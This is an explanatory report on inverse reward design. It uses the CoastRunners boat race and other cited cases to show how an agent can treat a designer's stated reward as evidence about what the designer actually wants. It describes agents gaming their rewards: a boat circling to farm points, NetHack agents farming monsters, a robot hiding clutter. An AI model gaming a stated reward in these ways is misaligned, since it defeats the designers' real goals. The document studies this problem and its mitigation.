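# Stated Rewards and Underlying Preferences: How a Learner Can Stay Uncertain Whether a Person Wants a Score or a Win

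## A boat race in which points and winning come apart

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A person, called the designer, supplies a reward function, a rule that turns what happens into a number. A learning program, called the agent, tries many courses of action and gradually shifts toward the ones that earn more reward.

Designers can rarely put everything they care about into such a rule, and they tend to reward something related that is easier to count. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising behaviour in machine learning, gives the example of a household robot. Its owner wants every object in its proper place, but the reward is based on visible clutter, so the robot can earn a high reward by hiding things under tables.

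The *stated reward* is the function or goal that the designer writes down, which many papers call the proxy reward. The *true reward* is the function that would express what the designer wants, and the agent never observes it. This report is about how an agent can learn about the true reward from the stated one without assuming that the two are identical or that it knows how they differ. Much of the literature illustrates the problem with a boat race in a computer game.

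### CoastRunners, 2016

In 2016 OpenAI was building Universe, a platform on which an agent could play ordinary computer games by looking at the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. Many of these were Flash games, small games that run in a web browser. They stored their success criteria in memory in too many different ways for engineers to extract them from there. According to OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), the engineers instead trained a network to read the score off the screen and gave that number to the agent as its reward.

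OpenAI trained agents on games including CoastRunners. Most players think the goal is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But they earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing around the course. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei wrote that the team had assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, so it included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

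The trained boat did not finish the race. It found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to reach them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It still scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than any boat could by completing the course normally.

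Retellings differ on where the points came from. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes them as a shaping reward, an extra reward that researchers add along the way to make a task easier to learn. OpenAI itself reported that they were the game's score. So the designers adopted a reward that somebody else had written for human players. Stating a goal often involves no more than adopting an existing measure in this way.

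The fault lay in the combination of the reward and the course, and the same reward might have done no harm on a different course. Dharna and colleagues observe that giving points for items along a path is a sensible way to get a boat to follow the path, until the items start to reappear. They think the boat would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been slightly different or if there had been no lagoon.

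Similar behaviour appeared both before and after CoastRunners. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a 1998 case in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for steering a bicycle closer to a goal, and it learned to circle the goal at varying distances, collecting reward without arriving. In a 2021 competition on the dungeon game NetHack, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points. Dharna and colleagues point out that the organisers had little alternative to the score, since so few agents get anywhere near completing the game that a reward for completion alone would have taught them nothing. They also argue that recent large models have not removed the problem and can make it worse.

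Researchers still use a simplified boat race on a five-by-five grid. In the version in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), the agent loses 1 point for each step and gains 3 for entering an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow. The environment also tracks a true return that the agent does not see. An agent that steps on and off a single tile collects the 3 points repeatedly while its true return stays at zero. Agents trained on the stated reward found this exploit by themselves, so the experimenters produced some well-behaved agents by training on the true return, which is possible only when someone has already written down the true reward.

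### Three responses to a stated score

Suppose a designer has asked for points. A *literal agent* maximises this stated reward as if it were certainly the true reward. The CoastRunners boat was a literal agent by construction, because ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent a number to increase and no way to represent uncertainty about whether that number is the true reward.

Another option is to assume that the person really wants to win. This is the natural reaction to the story, and OpenAI listed several ways to build in this assumption. An agent could imitate human players, the vast majority of whom would try to complete the course. People could watch some of its runs and rate them. Or the agent could train on many similar games and work out a "common sense" reward for this one, which would favour finishing because that is the usual aim of racing games. But Clark and Amodei warned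 that an agent trained this way on many racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road matters little in a new setting where the stakes are higher.

A more basic difficulty with assuming that people want to win is that some of them want the score. On 5 May 2016 Wes Copeland set the record for the arcade game Donkey Kong with 1,218,000 points. He reached the last stretch without losing a life and then, according to KitGuru's *Donkey Kong champion posts possible perfect score* (2016), deliberately lost three of his four remaining lives to collect more points before the screen on which the game ends. A machine designed to help him on the assumption that players want to stay alive would have hindered him. Other players care about points too. Donkey Kong enthusiasts have fought over the scoreboard for more than 35 years, writes Swatman in *Meet the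 Donkey Kong legend who achieved a perfect score*, and Richard Bartle's *Players Who Suit MUDs* (1996), a study of people who play shared text-based adventure games, describes a category of "achievers" whose main goal is to gather points and rise in levels.

Researchers can want the score too. Krakovna and colleagues argue that when researchers use games as a benchmark for learning algorithms, the question is whether the algorithm can achieve the objective it was given, and finding a loophole that achieves it is "a good sign". The loophole becomes a failure when somebody cares about the outcome that the objective was meant to represent. CoastRunners was part of a benchmark, so the circling boat was arguably a success by that standard, although Clark and Amodei plainly regarded it as a failure. Around the same time, Clark wrote about another racing game, Neon Racer, in *Building Better AI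 with Kongregate Games*, a post for the games site's developer blog. Clark described with approval an agent that had learned to gain points by hitting red cars and avoiding purple ones, and treated top scores as a mark of mastery. An agent with a fixed rule that points in racing games are a distraction would not have done what Clark wanted in Neon Racer.

The remaining response is to keep both readings open. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that an agent treat the stated reward as an observation about what the designer wants. Their method, also called inverse reward design (IRD), infers the true reward from the stated reward and the environment the designer had in mind. They mention the boat race, where winning and points can go together while the designer is writing the reward but not later, and they want agents to "hedge their bets between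 winning and points". This is more demanding than either of the simpler responses, because the agent needs a list of things the person might want, a probability for each, and some account of how people come to state the rewards they do.

### Terms for describing the doubt

A *trajectory* is everything that happens in one attempt, such as one run of the boat from the starting line until time runs out. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick its next action in each situation, which may involve chance. Training changes the policy, the policy produces trajectories, and the reward function assigns each trajectory a number.

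Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build that number out of *features* and *weights*. A feature is something measurable about a trajectory, and its weight is how much each unit of it counts. For the boat, two features are enough:

reward = (weight on points × points collected) + (weight on winning × 1 if the boat wins, 0 if it does not)

A person who cares only about points puts a weight of zero on winning, and vice versa. Uncertainty about what someone wants then becomes uncertainty about two numbers, which is much easier to calculate with. But the agent can consider only preferences that some choice of weights can express. If the designer also wants the boat not to catch fire, these two features cannot represent that.

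The agent represents its uncertainty about the true reward as probabilities. The *prior* is the probability it gives each candidate reward before considering the evidence. The *likelihood* is the probability of the evidence if a given candidate were the true reward, such as the probability that a designer who wanted wins would ask for points. The *posterior* is the probability of each candidate after considering the evidence. To calculate it, the agent multiplies each prior by the matching likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Evidence that is equally probable under every candidate therefore does not change the probabilities.

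A likelihood has to come from some model of how people behave. If people always chose the best option available, a single slip would rule out the truth for good. Researchers therefore often use the *noisy-rational model*, in which a person picks better options exponentially more often than worse ones:

probability of choosing an option ∝ exp(β × value of that option to the person)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and exp is the exponential function. The parameter β (beta) sets how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large the person almost always takes the best option. With two options and β = 1, the person picks the better one about 73 percent of the time if it is worth 1 unit more, and about 95 percent of the time if it is worth 3 units more, so larger mistakes are rarer than smaller ones. With β = 0.1, the person picks the better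 option only about 57 percent of the time for the same 3-unit gap. Interpreting a value of β requires knowing the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

In inverse reward design, this model describes the designer's choice of which reward to write down, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use β for how close to optimal they assume the designer to be.

### The running example

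The example used from here on has one designer, one boat and two courses. The designer states a reward equal to the points collected. The practice course is the *design environment*, the situations the designer considered or tested in when stating the reward. The lagoon course is the *deployment environment*, where the agent acts later.

On the practice course, the boat can finish, for 10 points and a win, or drift, for 4 points and no win. On the lagoon course, it can finish, for 10 points and a win, or loop, for 30 points and no win. The two candidates for the true reward are "wants score", which puts a weight of 1 on points and 0 on winning, and "wants winning", which puts a weight of 0 on points and 10 on winning.

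| Course | Route | Points | Win | Value under "wants score" | Value under "wants winning" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | Finish | 10 | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| Practice | Drift | 4 | No | 4 | 0 |
| Lagoon | Finish | 10 | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| Lagoon | Loop | 30 | No | 30 | 0 |

On the practice course, finishing beats drifting by 10 to 4 if the designer wants score and by 10 to 0 if the designer wants to win. A designer who asks for points and watches the boat practise will therefore see it finish the race and have no cause for complaint in either case. On the lagoon course, looping beats finishing by 30 to 10 if the designer wants score, but finishing beats looping by 10 to 0 if the designer wants to win, and the literal agent loops in either case.

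The agent in this example always takes the route with the highest value under whatever reward it has. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that the designer expects the agent to be only approximately optimal and sometimes take worse routes. Assuming perfect optimisation simplifies the arithmetic, because an agent whose reward equals points is then certain to finish on the practice course. It also suits the problem, because a weak learning algorithm may never discover the loop. Krakovna and colleagues expect that stating the intended task correctly will matter more as algorithms get better at finding such solutions.

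The numbers are invented, and the gap between 30 and 10 is far wider than the 20 percent by which the real boat outscored human players. Finishing is worth 10 under both readings only because that scale is convenient, not because a win pleases one designer exactly as much as ten points please another. The example also leaves out people who want both points and a win, such as a player who would like to win with a high score and so has positive weights on both features.

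The example also differs from the history in one respect, because OpenAI had no separate practice course for CoastRunners and trained its boat on the course with the lagoon. The practice course represents the kind of race the researchers seem to have had in mind when they assumed the score would reflect finishing.

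## Treating a stated reward as evidence about what the person wants

In the running example, the agent has two candidates for the true reward and one piece of evidence, the designer's request for points. Inverse reward design is a rule for working out how much that request should change the agent's probabilities. The amount depends on which course the designer had in mind, and if it was the practice course, the probabilities should stay the same.

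### The designer's problem and its inverse

IRD starts from the *reward design problem*, an idea that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues borrow from 2010 work by Satinder Singh and colleagues. It has four parts: a true reward, a design environment, a set of rewards the designer could write down, and a model of what the agent will do in that environment given each one. The designer has to pick the reward that makes the agent behave well, as judged by the true reward.

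Suppose the boat's designer can choose between two rewards. "Score" gives 1 per point, and "win" gives 10 for a win and nothing for points. The designer expects the boat to take whichever route gives the most reward under the one chosen.

Singh and colleagues studied agents with limited abilities, which sometimes do better when they pursue a reward other than the one the designer cares about. In IRD, the designer has limited abilities instead. The stated reward may differ from the true one because people make mistakes or stop adjusting a reward once the behaviour they see looks right.

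The agent faces the inverse problem. It has to work out the true reward from the design environment, the rewards the designer could have chosen, how an agent would have behaved under each, and which one the designer chose. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Dylan Hadfield-Menell described this as a game with two turns. The person looks at a design environment and picks a reward. The robot then goes to a different environment, which the person did not know about in advance, and tries to do well there by the person's real standard.

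Hadfield-Menell's example was a company that makes robots for tidying living rooms. The company builds a warehouse full of mock homes and hires roboticists, who adjust the reward until the robot behaves well in all of them. Once the robot leaves the warehouse, it can treat this tuning as good evidence that the reward produces the right behaviour in homes like those, but as much weaker evidence for homes containing something the warehouse lacked.

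The single assumption connecting the two problems is that a designer is likely to state a reward to the extent that it produces truly good behaviour in the design environment. Under this assumption, the designer is no more likely to choose a reward that looks just like the true one than a very different one that leads to equally good behaviour. So if two candidates for the true reward would have produced similar behaviour in the design environment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues want the agent to treat them as equally likely, even if one is exactly what the designer wrote.

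Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, gives a reason to ask people for a reward function even if the agent will not take it at face value. An agent that infers preferences from actions will repeat a person's action only if some preference would make that action the best one available, and people often cannot produce such actions. For example, nobody can control a robot arm with seven joints by setting its motors directly. But the agent can work out which behaviour is best under any reward a person writes down, so a person who states a reward always points to behaviour that would be best under some preference.

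### The likelihood and the posterior

Under the noisy-rational model, the assumption becomes a formula:

P(s | w, M) = exp(β × w·φ(s)) / Z(w)

The symbols have these meanings:

- s is the stated reward.
- w is a candidate for the true reward, written as a list of weights.
- M is the design environment.
- φ(s), pronounced "phi of s", is the average total of each feature when the agent pursues s in M. For the boat it is a pair of numbers, the points collected and whether the boat wins.
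- w·φ(s) is what that behaviour would be worth if w were the true reward: each feature total times its weight, added up.
- β is how reliably the designer chooses well.
- Z(w) is the *normalising constant*, the sum of exp(β × w·φ(s′)) over every reward s′ that the designer could have stated. Dividing by it makes the probabilities of all those options add up to one.

The posterior then follows in the usual way:

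P(w | s, M) ∝ P(s | w, M) × P(w)

where P(w) is the prior probability of the candidate.

The stated reward enters these formulas only through φ(s), the behaviour it leads to in the design environment. The agent never compares the weights the designer wrote with the weights it is considering.

### One request on two courses

Suppose the two candidates have equal priors and β is 0.2. On the practice course, the boat finishes whether the designer writes "score" or "win", and finishing is worth 10 under both candidates. The probability that the designer writes "score" is therefore exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(2)), or 0.5, under either candidate, so the posterior stays at 50:50.

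On the lagoon course, the reward "score" makes the boat loop and the reward "win" makes it finish. A designer who wants score values looping at 30 and finishing at 10, and so writes "score" with probability exp(6) / (exp(6) + exp(2)), or 0.982. A designer who wants to win values looping at 0 and finishing at 10, and so writes "score" with probability exp(0) / (exp(0) + exp(2)), or 0.119. With equal priors, the posterior probability that the designer wants score is 0.982 / (0.982 + 0.119), about 0.89.

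| Design environment | Stated reward | Boat's route | Likelihood if the designer wants score | Likelihood if the designer wants winning | Posterior for "wants score" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | Score | Finish | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Practice | Win | Finish | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Lagoon | Score | Loop | 0.982 | 0.119 | 0.89 |
| Lagoon | Win | Finish | 0.018 | 0.881 | 0.02 |

The same words carry different information in different contexts. A designer who asks for points on the practice course hasn't shown whether they prefer points or winning, because they didn't have to choose between the two there. A designer who knows about the lagoon, expects the boat to circle in it and still asks for points probably wants points, though there is an 11 percent chance that they wanted a win and asked for points by mistake.

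On the lagoon course, writing "win" is stronger evidence of what the designer wants than writing "score". If the designer writes "win", there is only a 2 percent chance that they want score, because a designer who wants score would lose 20 units by mistakenly writing "win", while one who wants to win would lose only 10 by mistakenly writing "score".

Changing β affects the posterior only where the request is informative. On the lagoon course, the posterior for "wants score" would be about 0.66 with β = 0.05 and above 0.999 with β = 1. On the practice course, it stays at 50:50 for every value of β, so an agent cannot make up for an uninformative environment by trusting the designer more.

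The agent's conclusion depends on its prior on both courses. If it began by thinking that nine in ten designers want to win, it would still think so after a request for points on the practice course. The same request on the lagoon course would raise the probability that the designer wants a score from 10 percent to about 48 percent.

Some experimental evidence suggests that demanding environments make a stated reward more informative. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) asked people to set the weights of a reward with sliders until a simulated agent followed a given path through a grid. In one experiment, with 80 participants, they varied how many rewards would have produced the right path. Environments in which few rewards worked were harder for the participants, but the resulting rewards led to lower *regret* in new environments,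 meaning that the agent lost less true reward relative to the best it could have done. The practice course is at the other extreme, since both rewards on offer work there.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses a model without this feature. It also treats the true reward as a random variable that the agent does not know, but it assumes that, given the true reward, the stated reward does not depend on the environment. Under this assumption, a boat designer who wants to win would be just as likely to ask for points on a course with a lagoon as on one without. That could be reasonable for a reward fitted to a large body of human choices, which the paper mentions as one way to produce a stated reward, but it poorly describes an engineer who watches the boat and edits the reward.

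### Which environment, and which alternatives

The calculation requires knowing which environment the designers wrote the reward for, and this can be unclear. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell gave two readings of "design environment". It can be the place where the designers tested the system, which is usually on record, or the situation they pictured while writing the reward, which the agent would have to estimate.

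The two readings give different results for CoastRunners, where the training course had a lagoon and the imagined one did not. With the numbers of the running example, an agent that took the lagoon course as the design environment would conclude with 89 percent confidence that OpenAI wanted points. That would misuse the method because, as Hadfield-Menell explained in the interview, IRD assumes that the designers have adjusted the reward until the behaviour suits the environment. OpenAI chose the score for the race the team imagined.

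The model also takes the design environment as given, although people choose test environments partly to show what they care about. Hadfield-Menell acknowledged that this leaves out a potentially large piece of information. For example, a designer who adds a lagoon to the practice course gives the agent evidence about what matters to them before stating any reward.

The agent also has to know what else the designer could have said. If "score" had been the only option, it would have had a likelihood of 1 under both candidates, and the posterior would have stayed at 50:50 even on the lagoon course. OpenAI's engineers were close to this situation, because they had no easy alternative to the score. An agent that assumed they could freely choose between "score" and "win" would read too much into their choice of "score".

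Listeners reason about alternatives in a similar way when they interpret speech, which linguists call *pragmatics*. "Some of the apples are red" usually suggests that not all of them are, though it doesn't strictly imply this, because a speaker who meant "all" would normally have said so. Formal models of this reasoning begin with an imaginary literal listener, who takes words at their dictionary meaning. The speaker chooses words to get a message across to that listener, and the real listener works backwards from the words to the message the speaker probably had in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that IRD has the same structure, with the designer as the speaker, the literal agent as the literal listener, and the IRD agent as the real listener. A designer who wanted a win passed over a better reward on the lagoon course, but had no better one available on the practice course.

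### Why the constant is hard to compute

With two possible stated rewards, Z(w) has two terms and takes a few seconds to compute with a calculator. In realistic cases, computing it takes more work than any other part of the method, but the agent cannot leave it out.

Suppose the agent were considering a third candidate, a designer who values every route at 50. On the practice course, the numerator of the likelihood is exp(10), about 22,000, for this candidate and exp(2), about 7, for the other two. An agent that didn't divide by the constant would become almost certain that the designer values every route at 50. Dividing by the constant gives the correct likelihood of 0.5, because such a designer has no reason to prefer one stated reward to another and would write "score" only half the time. More generally, the constant measures how good the behaviour would have been under all the other possible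 stated rewards, so a candidate's likelihood does not rise merely because it assigns a higher value to every outcome.

To compute Z(w) exactly, the agent has to solve a planning problem for every reward the designer might have stated, working out what an agent pursuing that reward would do in the design environment. With 20 features and only three possible weights for each, there are already about 3.5 billion such rewards. If the weights can take any value, there are infinitely many. Statisticians call a likelihood of this kind *doubly intractable* because, in addition to the usual difficulty of calculating a posterior, the likelihood contains a second constant that has a different value for each candidate w.

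Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer two ways around this.

**Sampling stated rewards.** The agent draws a limited number of possible stated rewards at random, plans for each of them once, and adds up the results in place of the full sum. It can reuse those plans for every candidate it considers. The authors found that it helped to include the candidate itself among the sampled rewards, as if the designer could have written down exactly what they wanted:

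Z(w) ≈ exp(β × w·φ(w)) + sum over the sampled rewards sᵢ of exp(β × w·φ(sᵢ))

The formula printed in 2017 lacks the exponential in the first term, which Hadfield-Menell restores in the 2021 dissertation. The dissertation also suggests that the extra term helps because the largest term in a sum of exponentials tends to dominate, and no behaviour is worth more under w than that of an agent that pursues w.

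In the lagoon course, the full constant for a designer who wants score is exp(6) + exp(2), or about 403 + 7. If the sample contained only "win", the agent would use 7 instead of 411 and compute a "probability" of about 55 for the request for points. Including the candidate prevents this, but requires solving one new planning problem for each candidate.

**Borrowing a constant from inverse reinforcement learning.** Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from *demonstrations*, examples of someone doing the task. In its maximum-entropy form it assumes that a demonstrator picks each trajectory with probability proportional to exp(reward of that trajectory). It therefore has a normalising constant of its own, a sum over trajectories instead of stated rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this constant, raised to the power β:

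P(w | s, M) ≈ proportional to P(w) × exp(β × w·φ(s)) / (sum over all trajectories ξ of exp(w·φ(ξ)))^β

where φ(ξ) stands for the feature totals of a single trajectory. The agent no longer has to imagine every reward the designer might have written and plan for each one.

This version can be interpreted as ordinary IRL on imaginary demonstrations. The agent works out what it would do in the design environment if it took the stated reward literally, then runs IRL as if the designer had demonstrated that behaviour β times. A larger β represents more trust in the designer. β need not be a whole number, and in the boat race it is one fifth.

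The results for both courses are close to the earlier ones. On the lagoon course, the imaginary demonstration is a loop. A demonstrator who wants score would almost certainly produce it, while one who wants to win would produce it about once in 22,000 tries. Raising those probabilities to the power 0.2 gives about 1 and 0.135, and the posterior for "wants score" is 0.88, compared with 0.89 from the exact calculation. On the practice course, the posterior is within 0.02 percentage points of 50:50.

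The small discrepancy on the practice course points to a real difference between the methods. Neither "score" nor "win" would make the boat drift, so the exact calculation ignores drifting. But a demonstrator could drift, and would do so slightly more often if they cared about points, since drifting earns 4 of them. With β at 0.2 this hardly matters. With β at 1,000, the agent would imagine a thousand runs in which nobody ever drifted, and it would put the chance that the designer wants score at only 8 percent, while the exact posterior would still be 50:50. The approximation can therefore favor one reward even when the designer's choice gave no evidence for either, and high trust in the designer makes this worse.

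### Adding up several statements

Designers usually test a reward in new environments and revise it when they find a fault, but a revision for one environment often breaks the agent's behaviour in another. Ratner and colleagues let designers write a separate reward for each environment. The agent treats each one as evidence about a single true reward and combines the evidence by multiplying the likelihoods.

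Suppose the boat's designer asks for points on the practice course and for a win on the lagoon course. An agent that took both requests literally would have two conflicting goals and no way to tell which one applies on a third course. An agent that treated them as evidence about what the designer wants would find no conflict. The first request is uninformative and the second points strongly to winning, so together they give "wants winning" a probability of 98 percent.

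Ratner and colleagues compared this procedure with the usual one, in which a designer looks for a single reward that works in all the environments at once. Thirty people designed rewards for a grid world, and 60 did so for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Averaged over the two studies, designing separate rewards took 51.4 percent less time and led to 69.8 percent less regret in new environments.

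Those figures combine two changes, since the participants worked differently and the agent also interpreted their rewards differently. A further comparison in the grid world helps to separate these changes, because the researchers used IRD to interpret single rewards that people had designed in the usual way. Regret was lower than when the agent followed the same rewards literally, though still higher than with separate rewards. So treating a reward as evidence helped even when the designer did nothing new. In all of these studies, however, the researchers showed participants the path that the agent ought to take, so we can infer little from them about people who are still deciding what they want.

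*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) applies the same likelihood to the whole cycle of testing and revision. The agent treats each revision of the reward as further evidence and interprets it in light of the environments the designer had seen by then. In ordinary practice, the latest version replaces the earlier ones.

### How far the method has scaled

All of this work used small problems. The robot arm's reward had four features, and the reward for He and Dragan's simulated car merging into another lane had six. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, used 20 features for choosing among 100 flights and for moving around a ten-by-ten grid. They usually considered a million candidate rewards, but used only 10,000 when the designer could state any reward on the list, to keep the exact calculation feasible.

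Part of the difficulty is that the original method uses linear rewards, in which each feature has one fixed weight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that receives the colour of the ground as amounts of red, green and blue. Probably no set of weights on those three numbers matches a person's preferences about grass and dirt, so the true reward would not be among the candidates.

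Mindermann and colleagues relaxed this restriction for the true reward only. Their simulated designers chose among linear rewards, while the agent inferred true rewards that also depended on combinations of features. A boat owner has this kind of preference if a win counts for more when the score is high. The stated reward does not need the same form as the true one because it matters only through the behaviour it produces. The approach required a series of carefully chosen questions, but it performed better than repeated use of plain IRD. When the agent in the same experiment wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear, it became confident but still performed badly in new environments.

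Neural networks could in principle represent much richer rewards. He and Dragan note that the weights in their formulas could be those of a network, although the reward in their driving task is a weighted sum. Mindermann and colleagues suggest that all the candidate rewards could share every layer of a network except the last, so that each candidate would still be a list of weights, but on features the network had learned. They see no conceptual obstacle to working in realistic environments, and leave the practical difficulties of inference in more complex spaces to future work.

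The other bottleneck is planning. Even with the approximations, the agent has to work out how it would behave under many different rewards, and in a complex environment, doing this for a single reward can take a full training run. Mindermann and colleagues store the results for reuse, which reduces the number of runs but not the computation each one requires. The original authors hoped to use approximate planners, or agents that learn to adapt quickly to a new reward. In 2021, Hadfield-Menell still described faster computation through learning as future work.

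A project at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which supported the original work, tried to scale up IRD, but "it proved challenging to get working", according to Rohin Shah, who had helped develop the active version of the method. Shah was commenting on Armstrong's *Immobile AI makes a move* (2021), a research proposal about how agents extend their goals to unfamiliar situations. His comment does not explain what went wrong, so it is hard to tell whether the problem was planning, inference or something more mundane. Adam Gleave, who also co-authored the active version, replied that IRD's main attraction for Armstrong's problem was its explicit distribution over possible rewards, which other methods, such as Bayesian forms of IRL, also provide.

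As of late 2026, there still seems to be no neural version of the full calculation from a stated reward and its design environment to a posterior over true rewards, but recent work has applied neural networks to related problems. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a network to infer rewards directly from human behaviour, using examples for which the reward is known. A similar network might spare an IRD agent much of its repeated planning, but it would need many examples of stated rewards paired with the true ones. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts with a reward that a person has specified and trains a network to add a correction to it, in simulations of pandemic policy, blood glucose control and traffic. The network learns the correction from people's preferences between trajectories, so the method needs new feedback, whereas IRD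 would try to learn from the circumstances in which the designer wrote the reward.

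## Acting before the question is settled

After the designer asks for points on the practice course, the agent assigns a probability of one half each to "wants score" and "wants winning". If the boat then starts on the lagoon course, the agent needs a rule for picking a route without knowing which reading is correct. Given the same posterior, some rules lead it to finish and others lead it to loop.

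### Why averaging leads to the loop

The standard rule is to choose the route with the highest *expected reward*. To calculate this, the agent multiplies a route's value under each candidate by that candidate's probability and adds the results. Finishing is worth 10 under both candidates, so its expected reward is 10. Looping is worth 30 under one candidate and 0 under the other, so its expected reward is 15. The agent therefore loops, as the literal agent would, even though there is an even chance that the designer gets nothing from it.

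Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain why uncertainty has so little effect here. Averaging a route's value over the candidate rewards gives the same number as averaging the candidates' weights and then valuing the route once. In the boat race, the averaged reward gives 0.5 for each point and 5 for a win. An agent certain of this reward would take the same routes as one uncertain between the two candidates.

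The choice also depends on the value of a win, which nobody has measured. If a win is worth 40 under "wants winning", finishing has an expected reward of 25 and looping has 15, so the agent finishes. It switches to looping if a win is worth less than 20. The agent cannot infer the right value from the request for points, because the request's likelihood on the practice course is 0.5 whether a win is worth 10 or 40. Whoever builds the agent has to decide how to weigh a win for one possible designer against points for another, and that decision determines which route the agent takes.

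### Worst-case planning needs a reference point

*Worst-case planning* means finding each action's lowest value across the plausible true rewards, then choosing the action for which that value is highest. The lowest value is 10 for finishing and 0 for looping, so the agent finishes. It would finish for any positive value of a win.

The learner would also finish if it were 95 percent sure that the designer wanted score, because this rule ignores how probable each candidate is. In practice, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plan against a random sample of candidates from the posterior, so a candidate's probability affects whether the plan takes it into account. A candidate with a 5 percent probability appears in a sample of ten about 40 percent of the time, and in a sample of 100 more than 99 percent of the time.

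The trouble with worst-case planning is that rewards have no natural zero. A designer who wants score prefers looping to finishing by 20, and makes the same choices whether we write the two values as 30 and 10 or as 0 and −20. The noisy-rational model cannot distinguish these versions either. But the lowest value of a route depends on where each candidate's zero lies. The *reference point* is the outcome that counts as zero under every candidate, and changing it can change the route:

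| Reference point | Finish, if the designer wants score | Finish, if the designer wants winning | Loop, if the designer wants score | Loop, if the designer wants winning | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting line (no points, no win) | 10 | 10 | 30 | 0 | Finish |
| Practice run (10 points and a win) | 0 | 0 | 20 | −10 | Finish |
| The loop itself | −20 | 10 | 0 | 0 | Loop |
| All routes on the lagoon course | −20 | 0 | 0 | −10 | Loop |

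When the loop is the reference point, it gets zero under both candidates, while finishing gets −20 if the designer wants score, so the agent loops. In general, a route used as the reference point can lose only to one that is better under every candidate. Comparing routes by expected reward avoids this problem, and looping leads by 5 in every row of the table.

Hadfield-Menell recalled on AXRP that his first attempt at cautious planning "totally failed" and that it took him a long time to find out why. The inference had left each sampled reward with an arbitrary constant, so which reward counted as the worst depended more on those constants than on any real difference in preferences. To fix this, he had to specify a point on which all the rewards agreed. That point also determines what the agent falls back on when it is very uncertain, and someone has to choose it because the agent cannot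 work it out from the posterior.

The appendix to the original paper compares three choices:

- **The initial state.** The agent tends to stay where it is when the candidates disagree strongly about everything else.
- **The behaviour in the design environment.** The agent works out which feature totals it would have collected by following the stated reward there, and tries to match them.
- **The other available trajectories.** For each candidate w, the agent subtracts log(sum over all trajectories ξ of exp(w·φ(ξ))), so that a route scores well if it compares well with the alternatives.

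The boat finishes with either of the first two and loops with the last. Since the best route dominates that sum, subtracting the logarithm is almost the same as subtracting the best route's value, so the agent compares regrets. A designer who wants score could lose 20 units if the boat finishes, while a designer who wants to win could lose only 10 if it loops, so looping has the smaller worst regret. If a win were worth 40, this rule would choose finishing too, so the scale problem has returned.

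*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses regret to choose training environments. If only a few training courses have a lagoon, an agent that pursues points does almost as well on average as one that pursues wins, so training on the average barely penalises the wrong goal. Searching for environments where the agent has high regret will find the courses with lagoons. This method requires a trainer who can already measure the true goal, which the boat's agent cannot do.

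*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) shows the same kind of reversal in a small grid of red and white cells. The demonstration kept to white cells and led to the exit, but it left the penalty for each colour uncertain. From one corner, the shortest way out crossed a red cell. Two agents used the same posterior, and both acted cautiously by optimising for the worst 5 percent of 2,000 candidate rewards drawn from it. The agent that optimised total reward took the shortcut, because some of the worst candidates penalised white cells nearly as much as red ones and a detour crossed many white cells. The agent that optimised reward relative to the demonstrator avoided red, because the demonstrator had never entered a red cell.

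### One worst case per run or one per step

Worst-case planning also needs a rule for how often the worst candidate can change. The agent can find the single candidate that makes a whole run look worst, or find the worst candidate at each step and add up the results:

per trajectory: choose ξ to maximise min over w of w·φ(ξ)

per step: choose ξ to maximise the sum over steps t of (min over w of w·φ(s_t))

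Here s_t is the situation at step t. The per-step version is more pessimistic, too much so to be useful in the boat race. Suppose the boat collects its 10 points along the way and then crosses the line, with the starting line as the reference point. While the boat collects points, the worst candidate is "wants winning", which gives the points no value. When it crosses the line, the worst candidate is "wants score", which gives the win no value. Finishing therefore totals 0, the same as looping, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. It is guarding against a designer who cares about neither points nor winning, even though none of the candidates describes such a designer.

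Even so, the per-step version did much better in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' grid-world tests. They think its extra pessimism made up for having only a limited sample from the posterior. A per-step planner can avoid every dangerous kind of terrain if each kind is penalised by at least one sampled reward, whereas a per-trajectory planner needs a single sampled reward that penalises them all. Per-step planning is also easier, because each step has its own fixed value and ordinary planning methods still work.

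In the same preliminary comparison, the behaviour in the design environment worked best as the reference point. The researchers attribute this to their test maps being similar to the design map, so the agent could usually find a route like the ones it already knew. They expect the right reference point to vary with the situation.

### The Lavaland experiments

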